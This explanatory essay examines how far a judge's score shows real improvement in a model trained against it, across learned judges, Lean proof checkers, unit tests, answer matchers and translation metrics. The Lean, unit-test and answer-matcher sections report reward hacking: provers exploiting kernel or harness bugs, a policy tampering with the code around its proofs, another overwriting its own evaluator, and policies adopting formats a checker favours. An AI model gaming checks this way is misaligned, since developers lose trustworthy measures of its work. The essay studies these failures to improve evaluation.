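# When a policy can be evaluated with the judge that trained it

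## What a score from the training judge can and cannot show

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, mostly from the web, then adjust it in a second phase, post-training, to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt.

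For some tasks, the reward can come from a checker, a program that decides correctness by fixed rules, such as a test suite for code. Most of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way, so developers use a second model to score outputs. In the standard recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score any text, and the policy then trains against that score. Other developers instead give a general language model instructions for grading. A judge is any learned scorer of outputs, including reward models, prompted language models and the learned metrics that score translations.

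In a typical round of training, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, the judge scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely. The next round starts from the changed policy. Many recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from where it began training, a distance measured by KL divergence. Developers add this penalty because the reward is, as Lambert puts it, at best a proxy for what they want.

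A judge can also be used to change outputs without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In Lambert's worked table, one prompt has four responses scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the system keeps the first. The model's parameters don't change, but this still counts as optimization because the selected response is no longer a typical sample from the model.

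After training, developers want to know whether the policy improved, and the easiest judge to use is the one they already have. The training judge is the judge whose scores served as the reward or the selection signal, and circular scoring means reporting a policy's quality with the scores of its own training judge. *MedAD-R1* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in medical images, describes the risk that the reported improvement would partly reflect a policy that has learned to satisfy its own judge. To address this, it used one model, MedGemma-4B, for the reward and a panel of three models from different families for the evaluation. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on faithful reasoning in systems that answer from retrieved documents, separated the two roles less sharply. Its reward model learned from labels by Claude-3.7-Sonnet, and its evaluation judge was Claude-4.5-Sonnet. Both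 Claude models come from the same company, so they may well share some weaknesses.

The word "partly" is important in the *MedAD-R1* warning, because a policy trained against a decent judge often does improve. It is hard to tell how much of the rise in the score comes from that improvement.

### Three claims and two error rates

Suppose a developer reports that the training judge accepts 61% of a policy's outputs. A reader could take that as support for any of these:

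- The policy's absolute quality: about 61% of its outputs are good.
- Its improvement over the starting model, which scored 52.5%.
- Its rank among systems: it beats a rival that scored 57%.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) say that a benchmark has two purposes, quantifying performance and ranking models. Measuring improvement over the starting model needs separate treatment because it compares two versions of one model, only one of which was optimized against the judge.

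The simplest case to analyse is one where every output is either good or bad and the judge either accepts or rejects it. Good and bad here refer to a true label, a verdict from a source that people accept as correct for the purpose, such as an answer key or an expert. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. If a is the true share of good outputs, the judge's average score J is

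J = a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR

Three papers use this identity in different notation: *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). The identity also holds for a judge that gives marks out of ten, if TPR stands for the average mark on good outputs and FPR for the average mark on bad ones.

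The absolute claim holds only if J equals a. With an imperfect judge, that happens only when the judge wrongly accepts as many outputs as it wrongly rejects. Lee and colleagues work out which way the raw score errs otherwise. For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the score overstates the quality of weaker models, whose true share of good outputs is below 0.75, and understates the quality of stronger ones. This error occurs even if the judge was not used to train the model.

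Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that agrees with the true labels on a share r of outputs can still overstate or understate a model's quality by as much as 1 − r, because its errors may all be in the same direction. A judge that agrees with human labels 90% of the time can therefore score a model up to ten percentage points too high or too low.

### Splitting a rise in the score

To support a claim of improvement, a judge can be inaccurate, but its error rates must be the same before and after training. The symbols a, TPR and FPR refer to the starting model's outputs, and a′, TPR′ and FPR′ refer to the trained policy's. Although the judge's parameters are fixed, its error rates can change, because they are averages over a set of outputs and training changes the outputs. For example, a judge may accept 10% of the starting model's mistakes but far more of the trained model's, because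 those are more polished.

The change in score is

J′ − J = a′·TPR′ + (1 − a′)·FPR′ − a·TPR − (1 − a)·FPR

Now add and subtract a′·TPR + (1 − a′)·FPR, which is the score the trained policy would have received had the error rates stayed put. Collecting terms gives

J′ − J = (a′ − a)(TPR − FPR) + a′(TPR′ − TPR) + (1 − a′)(FPR′ − FPR)

The term containing a′ − a is real improvement, as scored by an imperfect judge. The rest is error drift, a change in the judge's error rates caused by the change in the policy's outputs. It consists of true-positive drift, a change in the share of good outputs the judge accepts, and false-positive drift, a change in the share of bad outputs it accepts.

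If a judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10, a starting model whose outputs are good half the time scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.525. If training raises the share of good outputs to 0.60 and the error rates hold, the score becomes 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61. The score rises by 8.5 points when the true share rises by 10, because the change in the share is multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.85.

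If the share of good outputs stays at 0.50 but the FPR drifts to 0.27, the score is again 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.61, and the policy is no better than it was. It could even be worse, since a true share of 0.45 with an FPR of about 0.33 gives the same score. Scoring more outputs does not help to tell these cases apart, because it only estimates J more precisely, and J is 0.61 in all of them.

A judge's bias cancels out of a comparison between two models if it is the same for both. If the judge gives every model three points too many, subtracting one score from the other removes the extra points. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training curves: a fixed bias shifts a judge's curve by a constant, so it cannot make one judge's curve fall while another's rises. Fixed error rates do affect the comparison, but only its size. In Fiedler's algebra, they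 multiply the true difference by TPR − FPR, which shrinks it but keeps its sign as long as the judge accepts good outputs more often than bad ones. Error drift does not cancel, because it is by definition a difference in the judge's errors between the two measurements.

When the judge starts out reasonably good, its false-positive rate (FPR) has much more room to rise than its true-positive rate (TPR). In the example, with half the outputs good, a TPR that climbs from 0.95 to 1 adds 2.5 points to the score, while an FPR that climbs from 0.10 to 1 adds 45. Zhou shows that the judge's pass rate can exceed the true share of good outputs, a, by at most 1 − a, since only bad outputs can be wrongly accepted. A judge can therefore overstate the accuracy of a policy that is right 95% of the time by at most 5 points, but can overstate that of a policy that is right 20% of the time by up to 80. The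 score can also understate progress if the policy finds a correct but unfamiliar way of solving problems, because the judge may start rejecting good outputs.

The split is slightly arbitrary when quality and error rates both change. If a rises to 0.60 while the FPR rises to 0.27, the score goes up by 15.3 points, which the formula divides into 8.5 of improvement and 6.8 of drift. Weighting the improvement by the new error rates, and the drift by the old share of good outputs, would reverse those two figures. The choice matters little, though, because neither convention counts pure drift as improvement.

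Claims about rank are even more vulnerable, at least when only one of the systems was trained against the judge. With a true share of 0.55 and the original error rates, the rival scores 0.5675, which rounds to the 57% above. It therefore ranks below the policy that reached 0.61 through drift alone, even though that policy's true share is only 0.50. Dorner and colleagues observe that a bias that is constant across models would leave rankings intact, but that the bias can depend strongly on the model. Fiedler shows that the sign of a comparison can flip when it does. Neither result depends on training against the judge. Circular scoring gives a further reason to expect the problem, because only one system's outputs have been pushed towards whatever the judge accepts.

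### Why fresh prompts do not settle it

The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test set of prompts the policy was not trained on. This helps detect memorization. If a policy has memorized good answers to the training prompts, those answers don't help it on new prompts, and its score drops.

Lambert distinguishes this failure, overfitting, from over-optimization. In overfitting, accuracy on the same task improves on the training examples but gets worse on held-out ones. In over-optimization, the policy gets better at earning a high score from the judge, but a higher score no longer reflects more of what the developers wanted. His examples are long, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful, and repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's output. Neither requires the policy to have seen a particular prompt before.

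Suppose a policy learns to end every answer with a claim to have double-checked it, and this gets more wrong answers past the judge. The habit works on any question, so if it raises the FPR to 0.27 on the training prompts, it will raise it to about 0.27 on the held-out ones. The two scores will match because the exploit has generalized, though a reader would normally take the match as a sign of healthy generalization. An exploit that worked only on the training prompts would leave a visible gap between the scores, but testing on held-out prompts won't reveal one that works on every question.

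To catch a policy that has thoroughly exploited its training judge, an evaluator has to use a scoring function that was held out of training. Lambert describes a set-up in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. Zhou audits the policy on questions that weren't used in training, which rules out memorization, and compares its final answers with a key that the judge never receives, which measures how far the judge's scores have drifted from correctness.

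Yang and colleagues test the policy on new kinds of prompts and score its outputs with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. The stronger judge is not used in training and serves as the reference, a stand-in for the truth. They concede that their test alone cannot rule out that the reference judge's errors also change with the policy. Its error rates are more likely to stay steady than the training judge's, because no reward pushed the outputs towards its particular mistakes. But where the two judges share a weakness, training that pushes outputs towards it affects both judges' scores.

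### Four conditions offered in defence

Arguments for trusting a circular score rely on one or more of four conditions: the judge is much more capable than the policy, the task is far easier to check than to do, the optimization was light, and true labels support the judge's verdicts. Each condition affects the decomposition differently.

The capability gap is how much better the judge is than the policy at the task. A strong judge should recognize nearly every mistake a weak policy can make, so the false-positive rate (FPR) starts low, and it stays low as long as the policy cannot make mistakes subtle enough for the judge to miss. Requiring a large gap is therefore mainly a way to limit false-positive drift. A large gap also brings the true-positive rate (TPR) minus the FPR closer to 1, so the judge's score rises by nearly as much as the policy's true accuracy. But training narrows the gap,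 because the policy improves while the judge does not change.

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can rank systems in reverse order of accuracy once they are more accurate than it is. This happens when the judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing answers with its own, and every system is right wherever the judge is right and on some further questions too. The judge is wrong on those further questions, so it counts each correct answer as a mistake, and the more of them a system gets right, the lower its score.

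How easy an output is to check depends more on the task than on whether the policy or the judge is stronger. Anyone who can read the rules can check a completed sudoku, however hard it was to solve. If a judge actually carries out a check like this, the TPR stays near 1 and the FPR near 0 whatever policy produced the output, and both kinds of drift stay close to zero. This could in principle remain true even after the policy catches up with the judge. But a judge may go by appearances even when a task is easy to check in theory. Zhou argues that a judge without a reference solution scores how plausible the answer looks, and that for most reasoning tasks recognizing plausibility is easier than verifying correctness.

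Light optimization is meant to limit both kinds of drift. If the policy's outputs have hardly changed, the judge's error rates on them cannot have changed much. But light optimization also limits a′ − a, the improvement the training was supposed to produce.

The trade is easy to calculate for best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps one that the judge accepts, if there is one. The judge is the one from the example, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.10. We assume that the model is right half the time on every prompt and that the judge's errors on different samples are independent.

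| n | Judge's score | True share of good outputs | FPR on the kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.713 | 0.257 |
| 4 | 0.949 | 0.861 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |

The judge is the same in every row, and no model is trained. Quality rises a good deal, but the score rises faster. The FPR climbs because the bad outputs that survive selection are increasingly likely to be ones the judge accepts. Quality then levels off at 0.905, the share of accepted outputs that are good. Real judges tend to repeat a mistake on similar outputs, so their figures would differ, and quality may not level off so gently. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) start from the observation that optimizing an imperfect reward model too far can make true performance worse.

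True labels measure the terms in the identity without holding any of them fixed. If experts label a sample of the starting model's outputs and a sample of the trained policy's, the developers can estimate both pairs of error rates and see how much of the rise was drift. Labels for the starting model alone are not enough, because solving the identity for a with the old error rates turns a score of 0.61 into (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.60 whether or not the policy improved. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the test, and training against the judge makes that assumption less likely to hold.

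*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) rejects this whole line of defence, arguing that using one model's judgment to justify another's is circular by construction and that neither a better model nor a calibrated evaluator can fix this. That seems right about a judge with no outside reference, since its false-positive rate can't be estimated from its own verdicts, however many there are. The argument seems too strong once the labels come from an answer key or an expert, because somebody has then measured how the judge's verdicts relate to those labels on a few outputs, and the judge only extends that relationship to many more.

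*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) defends its use of a judge by arguing roughly that the judge is anchored to human labels rather than replacing them, and that the paper reports the remaining error. However, that judge was used only for evaluation, and no policy had been trained against it, so training had not affected its error rates. The paper also discloses that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which biases the labels towards that verdict. For a training judge, people would have to label the trained policy's own outputs without first seeing the judge's verdicts.

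## Proof checkers and unit tests used in both training and testing

Almost nobody objects to using the same scorer in training and testing when that scorer is a proof checker. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. Researchers train language models, usually called provers, to write such proofs. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), the policy writes 32 candidate proofs of each theorem during training, and a proof earns the success reward only if Lean validates all of it. Papers on provers then report how many benchmark theorems the trained policy can prove, again using Lean to check the proofs.

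Proof checkers can be trusted as judges partly because they are sound, meaning they never accept a bad output. The usual defence is that checking a proof is easier than finding one, which is true but isn't enough to justify trusting the score. Running a program against a set of tests is also easy, and wrong programs often pass.

### How Lean checks a proof

1. A person, or another model, writes the theorem as a formal statement.
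2. The policy writes a proof, usually as a script of short commands.
3. Lean's front end expands the script into a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic rules.
4. The kernel, a small program, goes through the proof term and checks that every step follows a permitted rule and that the result is the declared statement.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), stresses that the front end is untrusted by design. If the front end garbles a script, or if a script is deceptive, the kernel should still reject the resulting term.

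Checking a proof this way takes no mathematical insight. The kernel can't find proofs, and it applies the same rules to a textbook exercise as to an argument no living mathematician could follow. The judge therefore doesn't need to be more capable than the policy, and the check still works when the policy is far better at mathematics than any human judge.

Heavy optimization doesn't weaken it either. If the kernel accepts no invalid proof, its false-positive rate (FPR) stays at zero whatever outputs training produces. The identity for the score then reduces to J = a·TPR, where a is the share of proofs that are valid. The score can understate a, for example when a valid proof exceeds a time limit, but it can't overstate it. In the earlier best-of-n example, an FPR of zero would have let quality climb towards 1 instead of levelling off at 0.905.

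The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far this can go. On November 20, 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to get through it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They gave four grounds:

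- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
- The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem.
- The proof is valid. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported file. The export is inert data, so malicious code in the original source could not interfere.

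The mathematician Andrew Sutherland posted a log of the checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel, nanoda, accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

### What the kernel leaves unchecked

Half of those grounds concern the statement, because the kernel has no information about what anyone meant to prove. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is trivially false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, since a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is accidentally too easy distorts a score more. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi,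 Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem whose assumptions contradicted one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

An audit of five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, used programs that look for defects and produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of them, a machine-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample to the theorem, shows that something is wrong. The total isn't an error rate, because it includes warnings that may be false alarms and counts copies of the same problem more than once. Tests on corrected subsets showed that the defects inflated some provers' scores and deflated others'. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identified 16 problems in one popular benchmark that can't be proved as written.

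The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and uses well-tested definitions, but other statements are much harder to check. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions. The same post estimates that, of the 290 or so papers OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

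Even when the formal statement is correct, a Lean proof doesn't establish that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that a model translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. The theorem in Lean is still proved, but the written proof needs a separate check.

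Axioms can also defeat the guarantee. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so if a file adds the theorem itself as an axiom, the kernel will accept a one-line proof. The kernel is working correctly, since the theorem does follow from the axioms in the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that evaluators list the axioms each proof depends on and forbid a shortcut that makes Lean rely on the output of compiled code, because compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

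The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple rule always leads back to 1. The disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed a week-old copy of nanoda because of an unrelated bug that a newer version had already fixed. De Moura's team pushed a kernel fix one hour after receiving a minimal example. Earlier that month Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean 2026, release notes).

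In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) was sceptical after the Collatz episode, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with a security-focused AI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. These mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from a false proof that somebody had put forward, so they don't fully answer Paulson, but they do suggest that a second kernel is worth running.

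Lean now ships with formally verified kernels. De Moura, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), describes con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that it is consistent, assuming that set theory is. The official kernel checked that proof, so the arrangement is slightly circular. This would do harm only if the proof about con-leche depended on a flaw in the official kernel and a later false proof exploited the resulting error in con-leche. Another version, con-ron, is written in a different programming language to guard against bugs in the compiler that built con-leche. All these kernels accepted the Riemann proof.

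### When the policy gets around the kernel

The more serious failures in training have come from software around the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear successful although no theorem had gone through normal kernel verification. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained this way will find any loophole that raises the reward. However, Breitner, who built con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to. These accounts can both be right, because reinforcement learning makes any rewarded output more likely, including one that exploits a bug by accident.

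The clearest measurements come from the Chinese company Meituan. The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, trained a prover on a reward that required the code to compile and the target theorem to be unchanged. Around the 80th training step, the pass rate shot up. The policy had learned to alter the surrounding code, which the reward script left editable, so that fake proofs passed. The team wrote a stricter check that analyses the structure of the whole submission, went back to step 80 and resumed training with the repaired reward. Then it had both versions of the policy write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

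| Checks applied | Policy trained on the old reward | Policy trained on the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Also, target theorem unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Also, no tampering in the surrounding code | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The old checks put the exploiting policy 29 points ahead. By the stricter check it is 21 points behind.

If the stricter check counts as the truth, the team's counts show that the old checks accepted 713 of the exploiting policy's 738 bad submissions, an FPR of 97%, and 203 of the other policy's 525, an FPR of 39%. The script's error rate depended heavily on which policy had written the submissions, even though the script followed fixed rules and contained no learned model. People usually associate this kind of error drift with learned judges.

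In the same paper, the prover also writes Lean statements itself by translating ordinary mathematical problems, and the kernel can't check whether a translation is faithful. The team therefore used a language model to judge whether translations kept the original meaning, both to filter training data and to score the result. With eight attempts per problem, the trained model got 100% on one benchmark. That score is circular in the worrying sense. The theorem-proving scores reported alongside it rest on Lean, but they also partly depend on the language model's judgment, because the team replaced some faulty benchmark statements with translations by its own model.

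*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, gives an example of how much error translation can introduce. It cites a system by Chen and colleagues that translates a model's answers into Lean statements and then tries to prove them. The system's precision is 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong, despite the final proof check.

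### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The check takes little compute and follows fixed rules, but it isn't sound, because a program that passes ten tests is right on those ten inputs and may be wrong on others.

Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of how often wrong programs pass tests. In a 2026 experiment, C. Zhang compared the original tests of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, with a much larger set. The original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the larger set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set had also rejected some correct programs.

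S. Rajan, also in 2026, had an automated attacker search for repairs that were known to be wrong but passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair bugs in real software. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. The second figure is more relevant to circular scoring, because training also amounts to many attempts with feedback. Having a language model write additional tests did not easily solve the problem, since 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct solution.

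An incomplete test suite doesn't always lead to drift. Zhang trained a policy on the leaky MBPP tests, and the tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out problems changed by 0.20. The amount of reward going to wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps. In that run, the policy benefited from the gaps in the tests but did not learn to exploit them more often, so the training score was too high by a roughly constant amount.

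Things go much worse if the policy can modify the tests. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. One model eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts, and solved 1.2% of the problems. Better tests would not have helped, since the policy could replace them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes attacking the reward program with deliberately bad outputs before training starts. This is a sensible precaution, but it can only reveal the gaps that those outputs exploit.

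### Answer matchers

For mathematics problems with a known answer, developers often use an answer matcher, a program that extracts the policy's final answer and compares it with a key. Unlike a test suite's, its most common error is rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based matchers accept on mathematics are correct, but the matchers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. The rejected answers are often correct but written in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2.

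In circular scoring, a matcher that rarely accepts wrong answers can still overstate improvement, even though it can't overstate accuracy by much. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time before and after training, but the matcher's true-positive rate (TPR) rises from 0.86 to 1 because the policy has learned the expected format. The score rises by 8.4 points with no gain in mathematical ability. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to add the formatting a matcher checks for, and one that switched to Chinese because its checker was rejecting correct answers in English. A developer can test for this effect by rescoring the starting model with a more lenient matcher.

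False accepts are less common than false rejects. E. Xin's 2026 audit of matching software, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, found a configuration that accepts numbers off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. Matchers also check only the final answer, so they accept a right answer that the policy reached through a mistake. This matters if the score is used to support a claim about reasoning rather than final answers.

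### Soundness on the outputs that training produces

Zhang's tests and Meituan's script both accepted wrong answers, but only the script's errors escalated, probably because the policy could learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe. They trained policies on arithmetic problems with a correct checker, then planted errors in it. When the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, the policy's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. When a planted error worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

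An unsound check can remain reliable after training if the policy can't reach its gaps, or if the gaps are too unreliable to be worth exploiting. A low FPR before training doesn't show that either condition holds, because the gaps may involve outputs that the starting model almost never writes, and a stronger policy may reach gaps that a weaker one could not. A developer using a sound kernel can rely on an argument that covers every possible output, but one using tests has to examine what the trained policy produced, for example by running extra tests not used in training or by reading a sample of accepted programs.

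*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs is a poor substitute for such a check. It compared a rule-based matcher with small language models that judge an answer against the answer key. One of these models, fine-tuned for the job, did well on a fixed test set. During training, the researchers regularly sampled 1,000 problems and rescored the policy's answers with GPT-4o as a reference judge. After about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned judge's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's scores, which later dropped steeply, and training eventually collapsed. The rule-based matcher's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's scores throughout. GPT-4o can also be wrong, but the policy's accuracy on separate benchmarks fell too, so the collapse was not just an error in GPT-4o's scoring.

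## Translation systems scored by the metric that selected their output

Most sentences have many good translations, and no fixed rule separates them from the bad ones, so machine translation has no equivalent of Lean's kernel. Researchers instead compare a system's output with a human translation, called the reference, and score the match with an automatic metric. At first they used these metrics only to measure progress. As the metrics improved, developers also began using them to choose training data, reward policies and decide which of several translations a system should return. Many then reported their results with the same metrics, so the field has years of experience with circular scoring.

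The older metrics measure how closely the wording of the output matches a reference translation. chrF compares short sequences of characters, and BLEU compares sequences of words. Both give a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference. Learned metrics are neural networks trained on human scores of earlier translations. COMET predicts a human score from the source text, the output and the reference, while BLEURT uses only the output and the reference. MetricX, developed at Google, predicts how serious the errors are, so a lower score is better. Some learned metrics, such as CometKiwi, need no reference.

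In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) define metric interference as using the same metric, or related ones, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. This is broader than circular scoring because it includes related metrics. Interference is direct if the metric is used to choose among finished translations, and indirect if it is used to change the model's parameters, for example by selecting training data or providing a reward. The researchers expected direct interference to distort scores more, and studied one case of each type.

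### Filtering the training data

For the indirect case, they trained Gemma-2B, a small general-purpose language model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample. The others used the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, on MetricX or on xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET. All three filters worked without references. These are some of the results for English to Chinese:

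| Training data chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each filter scores highest on its own metric, so these three metrics can't be used to decide which filter is best. But filtering beats random sampling on nearly all the metrics. Filtering with CometKiwi raised every score in all four language pairs tested, including chrF and BLEU, which share no training data with it. The improvement over the random sample is therefore probably real, though the size of the gain on CometKiwi itself is suspect.

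The filter put only mild pressure on the model's output, even though it kept just one example in 125. It selected training examples, and the trained model then wrote its own translations, with no metric used to choose among them. A quirk of the metric could affect the output only if the model learned it from those examples.

### Choosing among finished translations

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding is a common form of direct interference. The system generates a pool of candidate translations and uses a metric to score each one, with each of the others in turn as the reference. It returns the candidate with the highest average score. Suppose the metric gives candidates A and B a score of 0.9 when compared with each other, B and C 0.6, and A and C 0.5. The averages are 0.70 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.55 for C, so the system returns B. In statistics, Bayes risk is expected loss, and B would have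 the lowest expected loss if the right translation were a random draw from the pool.

MBR resembles best-of-n sampling, except that it selects the candidate most similar to the rest of the pool, as measured by the metric. It does not use the human reference to choose.

Pombal and colleagues applied MBR to Tower-v2-7B, a strong translation model, with pools of 20 candidates. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step and produces a single translation. For English to Chinese, they found:

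| Method | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 |

Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. BLEURT also fell slightly, while xCOMET and MetricX improved. The selection therefore looks like a clear success on COMET and its closest relatives but a clear failure on chrF. The results were similar with 50 candidates and with a model ten times larger. In the other three language pairs, the learned metrics gave consistent results for MBR, but chrF and BLEU still fell whenever a learned metric was used for selection.

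The rise in COMET is weak evidence that the translations got better, and the fall in chrF does not prove that they got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference. COMET selected the translations by comparing them with other candidates, but they also scored well on COMET against a human reference that played no part in the selection. This suggests that some features of an output raise its COMET score whatever the reference. If so, scoring against a new reference would expose the problem no better than testing on a new prompt.

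The contrast with filtering is imperfect because the filtering experiment started from a small model with a COMET score of 76.78, which left far more room to improve than Tower's 87.22. Pombal and colleagues also do not measure optimization pressure as KL divergence, so the idea that selection applies more of it than filtering is inferred from how the two methods work and how far the metrics disagree.

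The same problem occurred with language models used as judges. For Chinese to English, the researchers selected translations with Prometheus 2, a language model trained for evaluation, and with InstructScore, which scores a translation by listing its errors. Selecting with Prometheus raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore improved the InstructScore result from −6.07 to −4.86 and also lowered COMET and chrF. Each judge scored the translations selected by the other slightly higher than the greedy translations. A developer who selected with one judge and checked with the other would have reported an improvement and missed the fall in COMET and chrF.

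### Why a second metric may not help

The usual remedy is to evaluate with a different metric from the one used to select the output. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes, but most learned metrics have similar designs and training data.

To look for shared mistakes, Pombal and colleagues compared scores one translation at a time. They began with an ordinary improvement, from the 7-billion-parameter Tower model to the 70-billion-parameter one, both with greedy decoding. On more than 70% of the translations, chrF and COMET moved in the same direction. When they instead added COMET selection to the smaller model, agreement dropped to about 63%, and COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly a third of the translations. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average.

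In a published conversion table built from ordinary systems, a 2-point COMET gain corresponds to a 95% chance that people prefer the new system. The researchers warn against using the table here because selection has changed what a COMET point means, which is error drift even though the judge's parameters never changed.

Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same way, though less strongly. COMET's average fell from 87.22 to 87.06, much less than it usually does when chrF drops by 4 points. COMET scores were therefore still too high relative to chrF, even though COMET wasn't used to select the translations.

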